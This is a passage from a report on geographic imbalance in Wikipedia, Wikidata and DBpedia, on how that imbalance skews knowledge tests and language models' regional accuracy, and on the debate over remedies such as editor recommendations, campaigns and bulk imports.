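| Multilingual BERT | Korean | 16.4 | 28.5 |
| Korean BERT | Korean | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Multilingual BERT | English | 33.0 | 39.9 |
| English BERT | English | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| *South American countries* | | | |
| Multilingual BERT | Spanish | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| Spanish BERT | Spanish | 16.0 | 26.5 |
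| Multilingual BERT | English | 27.0 | 37.6 |
| English BERT | English | 26.9 | 31.3 |

Multilingual BERT did better on Western facts in all six comparisons, while the Arabic and Korean models did better on facts about their own regions. The Spanish model did much worse on South American facts than on Western ones, so sharing a language with a region did not always make a model better at that region's facts.

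The English model's lead on Asia is mostly an artefact of one relation, the country in which a film or other work originated. The model answered "Japan" so often that it got 79.7 per cent of the Asian questions right and 4.3 per cent of the Western ones. Without that relation, its scores would be about 35 per cent for Asia and 34 per cent for the West. This habit would have raised the model's score on a test with only Asian questions, but the paired Western questions revealed it.

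Keleg and Magdy also note that English BERT scored 37.9 per cent on the older test and 29.6 per cent on the Arab and Western set, while Arabic BERT rose from 24.4 to 27.7 per cent. They attribute these differences to the Western skew of the older test. The skew probably explains them in part, but the relations and the lists of possible answers also changed between the tests, so the drop in English BERT's score does not measure the skew.

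### How a skewed test can hide a skewed model

Many researchers build tests from Wikipedia or Wikidata, and many language models train on Wikipedia. BERT, for instance, trained on the English Wikipedia, the same encyclopedia that T-REx used to select its facts. The worry about circularity rests on four premises:

1. A model is more accurate about places that its training text covers well.
2. The test has more questions about those same places.
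3. The overall score is an average over questions, so places with more questions count for more.
4. People read the overall score as a measure of what the model knows about the world.

If all four hold, the score overstates the model's knowledge, and the places where the model does worst have little effect on it. The mix of questions can also change which of two models looks better. If model A gets 40 per cent of Western questions right and 20 per cent of the others, while model B gets 30 per cent of both, A scores higher when more than half the questions are Western, and B scores higher when fewer than half are.

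| Share of questions about the West | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 63.6%, as in LAMA | 32.7 | 30 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 10%, close to the share of population | 22 | 30 |

With LAMA's mix of questions, a developer would choose A, although B is better for most of the world's population.

The DLAMA results support the first premise for multilingual BERT, but the Arabic and Korean models show the opposite pattern. The third premise is the easiest to remove, because reporting a separate score for each region requires no new questions. LAMA has 7,794 non-Western triples across the 26 relations, which is plenty for a regional average but too few for some individual relations. For example, only 12 of the 383 employer triples are non-Western. Separate scores also wouldn't correct the skewed choice of facts within each region.

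A test with a balanced number of questions still favors well-documented entities if its source is skewed. Keleg and Magdy acknowledge that their test depends on what Wikidata contains, and they could not fill some of their quotas. They found 127 Arab triples and 1,000 Western ones for the original network of a broadcast, and 67 Arab triples and 468 Western ones for sister cities.

Equal quotas for each country also produce samples that aren't comparable. By Ma and Zhang's count, Wikidata listed 61 times as many Germans as Vietnamese in 2023. A test that took the 1,000 people with the longest articles from each country would cover the top 0.3 per cent of the Germans and the top 21 per cent of the Vietnamese. If article length is a rough guide to fame, the Vietnamese in the test would be more obscure, and the test would exaggerate the gap between a model's knowledge of Germans and of equally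 famous Vietnamese. It would also omit everyone without an entry, about whom the model probably knows least. Equal quotas are therefore fairer than skewed ones for comparing two models, but they give a poor estimate of how much either model knows about Vietnam.

### Newer tests from Wikipedia and Wikidata

LatamQA is a set of questions about popular and social culture in 20 Latin American countries. To build it, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, began with Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and followed their subcategories up to five levels down. A sociologist removed irrelevant branches, and a classifier trained on 500 hand-labelled articles filtered the rest, leaving 26,213 articles. A language model then wrote questions from the articles, with three wrong answers for each. The multiple-choice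 version has 23,499 questions in Spanish and Portuguese, with English translations. The researchers sorted the questions into subjects such as food, dialect and place names, using Wikidata's record of what type of thing each article describes.

| Model | Latin America, in Spanish (%) | Brazil, in Portuguese (%) | Spain, in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.2 | 65.9 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
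| Qwen3-430B | 75.8 | 70.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| PatagonIA, a Chilean model | 82.0 | 81.5 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-large | 85.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Every model scored higher on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America, by 2 to 10 percentage points. Part of that gap may arise because Karmim and colleagues followed Spain's categories only three levels down, so the questions about Spain may concern more central topics, which are easier. They also report that all models do better in the local language. That is true for Latin American Spanish, but Llama, Qwen3 and Kimi did slightly better on the Brazilian questions in English.

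Coverage is uneven inside Latin America too. Uruguay has 991 articles, about 290 per million inhabitants, while Honduras has 180, or about 17 per million. The answer key comes only from the Wikipedia articles, so a Honduran who gave the right answer where an article is wrong would lose a mark.

The skew is greater in ListQA, a set of 9,045 questions that people wrote from Wikipedia tables. Each answer is a list of 3 to 10 items, such as the college teams that went undefeated over a period. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) acknowledge that 78 per cent of the questions are US-centric. If a model's score on the other 22 per cent rose by 10 points, its overall score would rise by only 2.2 points.

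Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 36.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.7 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missing and invented items. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6 to 84.7. The low scores therefore mainly reflect limits in what the models could recall, and most of the questions are about American sport, entertainment and politics.

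Wikidata can also be used to score open-ended answers. *MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets models write freely about a culture, then uses Wikidata to identify the cultural items they name. This works across languages without writing or translating questions. In its tests, models tended to show more cultural awareness in English. A model that names a real Malian dish with no Wikidata entry presumably gets no credit for it, so part of the measured difference between cultures could come from Wikidata's coverage.

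In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that sample directly from OpenStreetMap and Wikidata for inheriting those sources' uneven coverage. Their 46,060 questions on distances, borders and other spatial relations come from three other geographic knowledge bases and cover 201 countries and territories. They divided places into 12 groups by national income and population density and sampled each group separately. Low-income countries have about 8 per cent of the world's people but 18 per cent of the questions, and models still did worse on those questions.

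However, two of the three knowledge bases are built from OpenStreetMap. Sampling by group ensures low-income countries have enough questions, but every question still concerns a place somebody has already mapped.

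## How far the skew reaches language models

The geographic imbalance in Wikipedia and the knowledge bases derived from it can make a language model worse only if it reaches the model, either during training or while the model answers a question. A geographically skewed test can hide how badly a model answers questions about Ghana or Yemen, but it doesn't cause the poor answers.

### Four routes into a model

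Developers can add triples during training. KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions of the language model RoBERTa, do this with Wikidata triples. KEPLER learns to predict missing words and missing triples at the same time, while CoLAKE reads an entity's triples alongside the sentence that mentions it. An entity with two triples contributes much less to this training than one with two hundred.

Developers can also turn triples into ordinary text to add to a model's training data. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, describe KELM, a collection of sentences that a program generated from all the triples in the English part of Wikidata. Women were about 20 per cent of the people in both Wikidata and KELM, so the rewriting kept the gender imbalance. It presumably keeps the geographic imbalance too. In 2023 Wikidata had about 98 times as many facts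 about Germans as about Vietnamese people, and sentences generated from it would have roughly the same ratio.

Retrieval, which DBpedia recommends to people building AI agents, brings in facts when somebody asks a question. If a town has no entry, the model relies only on its training. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes a comparison of models without web access, Google's Gemini with web search, and models with a purpose-built knowledge base about cultures. Search made Gemini slightly more accurate, and the knowledge base had mixed effects. Retrieval can also add its own skew, because language models that search the web for Latin American news use less local and less diverse sources than search engines do.

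The skew can also reach language models without a knowledge base, because they train directly on Wikipedia's articles. A town without an article is missing from both that text and DBpedia, so it is hard to tell which omission harmed the model's performance.

### The 58 per cent figure

Kronk introduces the 2026 audit of Wikidata with an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in which the chatbots cited or paraphrased Wikipedia in 58 per cent of definitional and factual queries. Kronk attributes this figure to *Study: Do LLMs Prefer Wikipedia?*, which A. Tange wrote for Magna AI in 2026, but the reference has no web address, journal or report number. Kronk also does not explain how the analysis identified paraphrases. Thousands of other websites repeat Wikipedia's facts, so an answer that resembles a Wikipedia article may not have come from it.

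Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* reports that Wikipedia received 29.6 million of 7.6 billion citations from five AI search and chat services, or 0.39 per cent. The sample consists of 977 accounts, probably businesses interested in their own products, so it may contain few encyclopedic questions.

The two figures measure different things, but that does not fully explain the gap between them. If every answer cited ten pages, and 58 per cent of answers cited one from Wikipedia, Wikipedia's share of citations would be 5.8 per cent, about 15 times Limy's figure. Either the questions were very different or most of the answers in the 58 per cent paraphrased Wikipedia without citing it. Until someone can examine the original analysis, the 58 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much chatbots depend on Wikipedia. Neither figure covers which countries' articles chatbots use.

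### Why a regional gap does not identify its cause

According to Kronk, it is well established that biases in knowledge bases pass directly into the AI systems that train on them or consult them. There is good evidence of this for models that learn only from triples, such as those Das and colleagues tested. Language models are harder to judge because they also learn from billions of web pages that have the same gaps.

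Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* that Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and the wider web all favour urban, affluent and English-speaking regions. The shortage of broadband, publishers and open statistics that keeps Ghanaian towns out of Wikipedia also keeps them out of online newspapers and government websites. A model trained without Wikidata would therefore still do worst on many of the countries that Wikidata covers worst.

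*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall rises with the size of a model and with how often a topic appears. This fits all four routes, because a topic with many triples usually has many web pages as well. Comparing countries cannot separate the two influences, however many countries a study includes. An experiment could do so by changing the knowledge base and nothing else:

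1. Train a language model on a fixed body of text plus a sample of triples with the knowledge base's usual geography.
2. Train it again on the same text and the same number of triples, chosen so that each country's share matches its share of population.
3. Train it a third time on the text alone, to see how much of the gap the text produces.
4. Repeat all three from several random starting points, since two runs on identical data also differ.
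5. Test every model, country by country, on facts from a source outside Wikipedia, such as official statistics.

Balancing the sample would require discarding European and American triples, because there are no more Ghanaian ones to add. The usual sample would then need to be cut at random to the same size. The test should also include facts that are in neither sample, because a higher score on the extra triples in the balanced sample would show only that the model had memorised them.

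The experiment takes much less compute for retrieval, because researchers can swap the knowledge base without retraining the model. None of the studies below ran either version with geography as the variable.

### Adding Wikidata to RoBERTa

Kraft and Soulier came closest, by comparing RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE on three tests of stereotypes. SEAT measures how strongly a model associates groups with particular attributes. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. StereoSet does something similar, but also lowers the score of a model that chooses nonsensical answers.

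| Test | Ideal score | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, average | 0 | 0.458 | 0.684 | 0.334 |
| CrowS-Pairs, average | 50 | 58.65 | 58.17 | 58.50 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality only | 50 | 47.80 | 47.80 | 44.03 |
| StereoSet, overall | 100 | 67.11 | 65.50 | 66.45 |

On two of the three tests, adding Wikidata made almost no difference to the average. On SEAT, one modified model did better than RoBERTa and the other did worse. The nationality scores are the only ones in the table that directly concern geography. CrowS-Pairs has 159 pairs of sentences about nationality, so the gap between CoLAKE and the other two models amounts to six pairs. The pairs also concern groups that have faced disadvantage in the United States, so they reflect American stereotypes.

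Kraft and Soulier then tested factual knowledge with LAMA's fill-in-the-blank questions about people, scoring those about men and women separately. RoBERTa ranked the right answer first for 19.4 per cent of the questions about men and 12.7 per cent of those about women. The figures were 21.0 and 13.8 per cent for CoLAKE, and 18.8 and 13.1 per cent for KEPLER. CoLAKE's extra facts raised its accuracy slightly on both sets of questions, but the gap remained.

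The study is evidence against the hope that curated facts will remove a model's bias. The KELM paper argued that information in knowledge bases usually comes from "more trusted sources" and that human editors remove inappropriate content. Kraft and Soulier reply that developers treat knowledge as neutral and forget who wrote it down. Their results do not show that Wikidata caused the bias, because RoBERTa already had it and had been trained on Wikipedia's text. They also did not compare accuracy by country, though the same method would allow it.

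Melotte and others varied the knowledge base in an experiment, giving the language models GPT-2 and T5 (in two versions) further training on ConceptNet and on a commonsense portion of Wikidata. After training on ConceptNet, the smaller T5 described Colombians, Afghans and Indians more negatively than average, and bias increased with the size of the knowledge base. The experiment is better causal evidence than a comparison of countries. However, Melotte and others scored the output with sentiment and regard classifiers, which were unreliable in Mehrabi and colleagues' audit of ConceptNet. They also studied stereotypes in commonsense data and did not test the effect of thin coverage.

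### Regional gaps in models up to 2024

In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) studied text from GPT-2 and BLOOM, early models that are far weaker than current ones. For each of 67 countries, they found the units inside the model that responded most strongly to news about that country. They then switched those units on, prompted the model with an opening such as "In Colombia", and collected about 112,000 sentences for each combination of model and news set. A program matched the people, places and organisations in these sentences to Wikidata entries, then to countries.

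The ten most-mentioned countries had a larger share of the generated text than of the news stories in all eight languages, so the models exaggerated an imbalance already in the news. The matching step misses some mentions. For example, a Ghanaian politician with no Wikidata entry does not count as a mention of Ghana. The same probably happens with the news stories, so comparing the two sets of shares is fairer than relying on either one alone.

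Decoupes and colleagues, who first posted their study in 2024, tested ten models, the newest of which date from that year. They used four indicators:

- how many of the world's 4,916 cities with over 100,000 people appear in a model's fixed vocabulary of common words (London does in BERT's, but Ouagadougou doesn't);
- whether the model can name the country a city is in;
- whether cities that are close on the map have similar embeddings;
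- how isolated each country's three largest cities are from the rest of the world in the model's embeddings.

For the last of these they define a distortion index:

distortion = (1 + semantic distance) ÷ (1 + geographic distance)

Semantic distance is the difference between two cities' embeddings, and geographic distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1. An index of 1 means no distortion. Two neighbouring towns with a geographic distance of 0.02 and a semantic distance of 0.4 would have an index of 1.37, meaning the model's embeddings place them further apart than they are.

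Cities in Africa, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia were isolated in the models' embeddings, while those in Oceania were close to cities everywhere else despite being geographically far away. BERT was sometimes better than Mistral at naming a city's country, although BERT has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Mistral has 7 billion.

The practical effect of these gaps was less clear. Decoupes and colleagues looked at how well four models had sorted tweets about 19 disasters into types such as rescue or damage. The earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico had the second and third highest average scores, 0.87 and 0.85, even though both countries are thinly covered, while Hurricane Dorian had the lowest, 0.69. The type of disaster mattered more than its location. The tweets may also have required too little geographic knowledge to reveal a gap, since about 85 per cent of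 the place mentions for Ecuador were simply "Ecuador", while tweets about American hurricanes named streets and states.

### Nigerian statistics in 2026 models

In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) ran a much tighter comparison by asking the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, and translated them into English. The correct answers came from each country's official statistics. A model that is right in English but wrong in Yorùbá has a language problem, while one that is wrong in every language probably lacks the fact.

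The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These are the average percentages of correct answers in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest scores.

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yorùbá | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

The gap between countries in English is 30 points, more than three times the 9 points that models lose when Nigerian questions are asked in Yorùbá. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the average by less than 2 points. For this kind of question, missing facts are therefore a bigger problem than language. Afolabi and colleagues note that Afri-MCQA, a study of everyday African culture, found the opposite.

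They also argue that online prominence cannot explain the gap, because the United States is far more prominent online than Britain, yet the two score almost the same. But both countries' statistics appear in so many places that extra repetition may add nothing, whereas Nigeria's may appear too rarely for a model to learn them at all. The comparison shows that accuracy does not rise in proportion to the number of web pages, but prominence could still explain much of the gap between Nigeria and Britain.

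The Nigerian questions also lack variety, since 81 of the 100 come from one report, the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. Across all languages, the models answered only 8.6 per cent of these correctly. They did much better, at 59.8 per cent, on 11 questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for. Afolabi and colleagues reject the idea that the survey was too recent for the models' training data, because the models did about as badly on questions about the 2006 census, at 9.2 per cent. But only three questions concern that census, so the comparison is weak evidence.

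In an English-only extension to all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 95.8 per cent of questions on culture right and 97.7 per cent on politics, but 26.0 per cent on statistics. Overall scores ranged from 28.8 per cent for Chad to 58.4 per cent for Morocco. Models struggle with numbers outside Africa too. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties where models scored 56.8 per cent on narrative questions and under 15.5 per cent on numerical ones. They think models do badly on African statistics because the figures, though public, are in tables inside PDF reports, while models train mostly on running prose. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it, and it does not involve a knowledge base.

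### Whether the gap has narrowed

On questions about official statistics, better models have a wider gap between countries. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the American and British questions in English and averaged 28 per cent on the Nigerian ones, a gap of 38 to 51 points. The averages for all eight models imply a gap of only about 17 to 25 points for the other five. The stronger models do better on all three countries, but most of the improvement is on the United States and Britain. Both groups of models still score roughly two and a half times as high on those two countries as on Nigeria.

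The skew narrows somewhat for everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) measures the average error in a model's estimates of norms in each society. The table uses the study's regions and gives the error after adjusting for a constant offset in a model's estimates. Lower values are better.

| Model | West | America | Asia | Africa | Africa minus West |
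|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

With the adjustment, the gap between Africa and the West nearly halved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and the error fell in every region. Without it, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.01, mostly because the error for the West rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while the error for Africa fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. A gap can therefore shrink because a model has become worse at the countries it used to handle well.

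On ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on those about the Americas and Europe. Every answer in ListQA comes from a Wikipedia table, so these gaps exist even for facts that Wikipedia contains. Outside the United States, most models scored highest on questions about South America, which does not fit a simple divide between rich and poor countries. The question writers chose popular subjects, and the South American ones may have been especially well known.

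Some tests show no disadvantage for Africa. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Velvet-14B answered 66 per cent of 341 questions about Africa correctly and 59 per cent of 4,288 about Europe. Apertus-8B scored 68 and 59 per cent. Both models are small, and the questions were not matched for difficulty. The quiz has 12 times as many questions about Europe, so it probably covers more obscure details there, while its African questions stay with famous places and people. Claude Opus 5 also did well on well-known facts in the 54-country results.

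Gaps also exist within a single language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on words and expressions from each country. Eight scored highest on Spain, and the lowest averages were for Equatorial Guinea and Chile. Chile is one of the richest countries in Latin America, so wealth does not explain its low average. Some scores reflect a model's answering habits more than its knowledge. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries because it hardly ever accepted an expression as genuine.

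Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave the same questions to several generations of Claude, Gemini and Qwen models but did not analyse how the regional gap changed between generations, so the trend is uncertain. The evidence suggests that the gap is small for famous facts, large for statistics and, for norms, has narrowed between two models from one company.

### Uneven coverage and distorted meaning

All the results above concern accuracy, which doesn't capture every flaw in a model's picture of the world. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) separate two problems. One is uneven coverage, where some regions appear too often in a model's output and others too rarely. The other is that ideas such as "forest" and "poverty" mean different things in different societies, so a model's answers will fit some people's understanding better than others'. A model could give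 the correct forest area for every country and still use a definition that suits only a few of them.

Coverage can be uneven even when every answer is correct. Asked 200 times to "Name a country, please", GPT-5.1 answered Japan 168 times. When asked "Please name a country", it most often answered Canada, 104 times. In another study that Janowicz and colleagues describe, researchers asked 11 models for examples of about 300 kinds of geographic feature. All 11 named San Diego Zoo as a zoo, 10 named the Everglades as a wetland, and 8 mostly named Paris as a city. The examples leaned towards the United States and "the West". Newer models may vary their answers less than GPT-3.5 did.

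Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring the strength of such a default by raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. The strength is the lowest temperature at which some other answer appears more often than a chosen threshold. For example, if a model that defaults to San Diego Zoo often answers Schönbrunn Zoo in Vienna only at a high temperature, the default is strong.

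Models' default answers also give reason to doubt that balancing a knowledge base would be enough. Moving the word "please" changed the answer from Japan to Canada, which should not happen if defaults reflected only how often each country appears in the training data. GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 attempts, while GPT-5, from the same company, named it in only 4. Training data probably determines which countries are candidates, and later training may determine which one a model names.

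The chapter tests understanding with an invented country, so facts about real places cannot help. Janowicz and colleagues asked five models to name the 30 largest cities, with populations, of an island nation of 60 million people. In many countries, city sizes roughly follow a rule in which the second city has half the population of the largest, the third a third, and so on. The models could describe this rule when asked, but only 2 of 25 attempts, both by GPT-5, applied it. No attempt kept the total within 60 million, and many passed it before the tenth city. Janowicz and colleagues present these as exploratory examples, and the island test does not compare regions. It shows that correct recall of city populations is weak evidence that a model understands how city sizes are distributed.

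### Matching place names in text

Geoparsing software uses geographic databases more directly than a chatbot does. It finds place names in text, such as news reports or emergency messages, and matches each one to a location. There is a Sydney in Canada as well as in Australia, so the program has to choose among candidates from a gazetteer or knowledge base.

A common rule is to choose the candidate with the largest population. GeoNames records a population of zero for most of its places in Africa and Asia, so under this rule an African village listed at zero would rank below any namesake with a recorded population, even an American hamlet of fifty people. *Geo-Semantic-Parsing* (2025) avoids such rules by following the links in knowledge bases. It can identify places as small as a building, but only if someone has created an entry for them.

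*Geoparsing* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2022) examined how the accuracy of geoparsing programs varies across the world. Earlier evaluations had mostly neglected this and focused on overall scores. According to Decoupes and colleagues' summary, the programs were generally accurate in Western countries such as the United States and Britain, and most of the poor results were elsewhere. *Geoparsing* concludes that earlier evaluations were "overly optimistic" and that the software needs debiasing before people rely on it. The programs it tested are now several years old.

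Newer systems compare embeddings of text instead of matching names letter by letter. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, tested five embedding models using a gazetteer of 51,249 places. When they asked one model for descriptions related to Australia, its top ten included Austria and the New Zealand city of Nelson, but not New South Wales or Tasmania. Unrestricted searches of the embeddings often led to very large errors. Narrowing the search through the gazetteer's hierarchy, from continent to country to province, improved results at a coarse scale but helped little with exact locations.

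Their test sets do not show how accuracy varies by region, and Horde-Vo and colleagues criticise most existing sets for their narrow geography. One of the four they used, WikToR, consists of 5,000 Wikipedia articles about places with ambiguous names, so it includes only places that have an article.

The descriptions that the models search can carry Wikipedia's imbalance too. Horde-Vo and colleagues wrote one set from the gazetteer alone, to avoid the bias in human writing towards popular places. For the other set, they looked up each place in DBpedia, found its English Wikipedia page, and checked that the page's coordinates fell within the place's boundaries. If the link was missing or failed the check, they tried a search tool for OpenStreetMap, and if that also found no page, they used a template that gives the place's location and surroundings. A Ghanaian district with no article, or with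 a longitude that had lost its minus sign, could therefore end up with only the template, while a German district with a long article would have paragraphs about its geography to match against a news report.

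## Arguments over correcting the imbalance

More data about thinly covered places would help the software that uses it, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should aim for balance between countries such as Ghana and Germany. People who agree on the size of the gap still disagree about whether to close it, how to do so, and who should decide.

The case for correction has four premises:

1. People and programs use DBpedia and Wikidata as if they described the world.
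2. Both knowledge bases describe some regions much more thinly than others.
3. People in the thinly described regions get worse service as a result.
4. The maintainers or users of the data can change this at a reasonable cost.

If all four hold, and equal service matters, somebody should correct the data.

### Objections to the premises

DBpedia contains what Wikipedia's editors chose to write about, and neither it nor Wikidata is presented as a complete record. A warning label could keep developers from mistaking DBpedia for a list of all the world's towns. But a program that looks up a town and finds nothing cannot determine whether the town is unimportant or nobody has entered it. The volunteers who could enter it rarely see the problem because, as Ripoll and colleagues note, Wikidata's contributors typically do not know how others use their work.

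Whether a region's coverage counts as thin depends on the baseline. Critics can choose a baseline that shrinks the gap, but none of the usual alternatives eliminates it.

The premise that the imbalance gives people in underrepresented places worse service has the least evidence. Geoparsing programs do perform worse outside the West, but nobody has balanced a knowledge base by country and measured what changed for users. A person in Accra may ask mostly about football and visas, so a thin entry for the Ghanaian town of Ejura would matter little to them. It still affects people who need to know about Ejura, including those elsewhere, such as staff at an aid agency.

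Whether volunteers can close the gap depends on what they can cite. In *How initiatives to narrow Africa’s digital gap are affecting women’s representation* (Raveloaritiana, 2026), Ruby Damenshie-Brown, a co-founder of Africa Wiki Women, describes struggling to find enough published information to write about African women during a 24-hour editing event.

### The case against aiming for parity

Wikipedia reports what others have published, so it repeats their omissions. If editors add unsourced facts to balance coverage between countries, the least reliable entries will be those about places where few readers can spot a mistake. This objection is serious but not decisive, because a lack of sources doesn't explain the whole gap. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people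 of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. Floods that appeared in the same international databases also got unequal coverage.

Population parity is itself a value judgement that every living person has an equal claim on the database. Giving every country equal space would favour Iceland over India, and following readers' requests would favour people who already read Wikipedia. The Wikimedia movement has made its own judgement openly. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Knowledge Gaps*, one of the movement's strategic goals is to support knowledge and communities "left out by structures of power and privilege".

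Exact parity would also require very large changes. Western Europe and North America have 14 per cent of the world's people but 53 per cent of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data. Lowering their share of statements to 14 per cent by addition would take about 14.4 million new statements about people from other countries, nearly six times the 2.4 million that exist now. Doing it by deletion would mean removing about 86 per cent of the Western statements, and would add no information about countries such as Ghana.

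Janowicz and colleagues call for debiasing but also warn that it could be abused. They write that debiasing depends on social norms that may differ between countries, ask whether the methods could be used for censorship and manipulation, and leave open "who gets a say". They think having many independent sources offers some protection but makes results vary more.

Correcting the imbalance by deleting statements can remove true ones, as Mehrabi and colleagues' filter probably did to statements about nationalities. Adding a Ghanaian town hides nothing, but additions can still mislead, because a government that supplies a list of villages also supplies its own names and borders for disputed territory.

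### Which part of the gap each remedy reaches

| Remedy | Adds missing entities | Adds facts to existing entries | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending articles to editors | No | Yes | Willing editors and sources |
| Editing campaigns | Yes | Yes | New volunteers and sources |
| Importing official lists | Yes, in bulk | Few | A reliable list |
| Extracting facts from articles | Rarely | Many | An existing article |
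| Community surveys | Yes | Rarely | Paid or willing participants |
| Reweighting in training | No | No | Some data on every country |
| Coverage statement | No | No | Entries with a known country |

### Steering editors

The best measurement of any of these remedies comes from a controlled experiment on the English Wikipedia. Houtti, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms*, modified SuggestBot, which sends editors lists of 30 articles that need work, chosen based on their past edits. SuggestBot checks candidates in order of relevance and normally passes over 461 before it finds a suitable one. For some randomly chosen places on the lists, the modified program kept going until it reached an article about the Global South, after 697 candidates on average. As a control, it filled other places with articles on other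 subjects that were about as relevant as the Global South ones.

From September to December 2022, 281 editors received 39,990 recommendations. They edited 50 (1.5 per cent) of the 3,284 articles that the program had picked because they were about the Global South, the same rate as for recommendations overall. Houtti and colleagues conclude that editors neglect such articles partly because they never come across them. They expect the gains to level off, because suggestions will eventually be too far from what current editors know.

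The Global South's share of the edited recommendations tied to one region was 29.3 per cent, up from about 22 per cent in the same months of 2020 and 2021. Its share of the recommendations had risen only from about 28 to 31 per cent, so the experiment probably does not account for the whole increase among edited ones. The comparison between years was also not randomised.

The absolute effect was small. Editors made about 1.8 edits to each article they worked on, and 32 per cent of all edits changed an article's content. If the 50 Global South articles were typical, they received about 30 content edits in nearly four months. Houtti and colleagues list as a limitation that India accounted for about a fifth of the edited Global South recommendations, but that is close to India's share of the Global South's population.

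### What campaigns record

Campaigns can bring in new editors, but their records mostly measure activity. Scholar Media Africa's *How Wikimedia Foundation is Celebrating Efforts to Improve Gender Equity in Africa* credits a women-led group with a 26 per cent increase in content about Kenyan women on Wikimedia projects from 2022 to 2024. Without a figure for content about Kenyan men, or about women in a neighbouring country, it is unclear how much of that growth would have happened without the group.

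The Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes a better design. Researchers compared 3,000 biographies that volunteers had written or edited at organised events with 8,000 other biographies, including those of men in the same professions. A geographic version could compare articles about Ghanaian towns included in a campaign with articles about similar towns outside it. Kronk cites AfroCROWD, Women in Red and Art+Feminism as proof that campaigns can measurably change representation, but these address race and gender, and it is an assumption that the same approach would work for countries.

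Improvements to Wikipedia articles also may not reach a knowledge base. In a Howard University course in spring 2026, students added 11,117 characters and 13 references to the English article on the Senegalese novelist Mariama Bâ, according to Wiki Education's *Knowledge Equity on Wikipedia 2024-2026 Articles*. This helped the article's readers a good deal but probably added very little to DBpedia, because its infobox extraction skips prose.

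A log from the Igbo Wikimedians User Group (2025) shows the opposite pattern. Several Wikidata entries, some from a project on Nigerian secondary schools, each gained exactly 203 characters and no references, which suggests that every entry received the same small addition. The counting tool may have missed references because it was designed around Wikipedia's reference tags. Each addition goes straight into a knowledge base, but it gives a reader far less than the students' work on Bâ.

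Campaigns also address gaps inside rich countries. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) lists the Wiki Loves Africa contest alongside a campaign to document rural Spain.

### A bulk import and a better ratio

Importing a gazetteer or a government list is the fastest way to add missing places, but also the easiest way to raise a representation ratio without giving readers much information.

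Suppose a knowledge base has a million places, with 20 facts about each. A country with 0.5 per cent of the world's people has 1,000 of these places, so the ratio of its share of places to its share of people is 0.2. A volunteer then imports 9,000 of its villages from a gazetteer, each with a name and four facts (type, country, latitude and longitude).

| Ratio calculated from | Before import | After import |
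|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.2 | 1.98 |
| All facts | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Facts other than type, country and coordinates | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The country has gone from a fifth of parity to nearly twice parity in place entries. Software that matches village names in flood reports would benefit from the new entries if the coordinates are right. Someone who wants to know a village's market day or whether it has a clinic would still find nothing. A similar import probably explains Yemen's high ratio in Wikidata.

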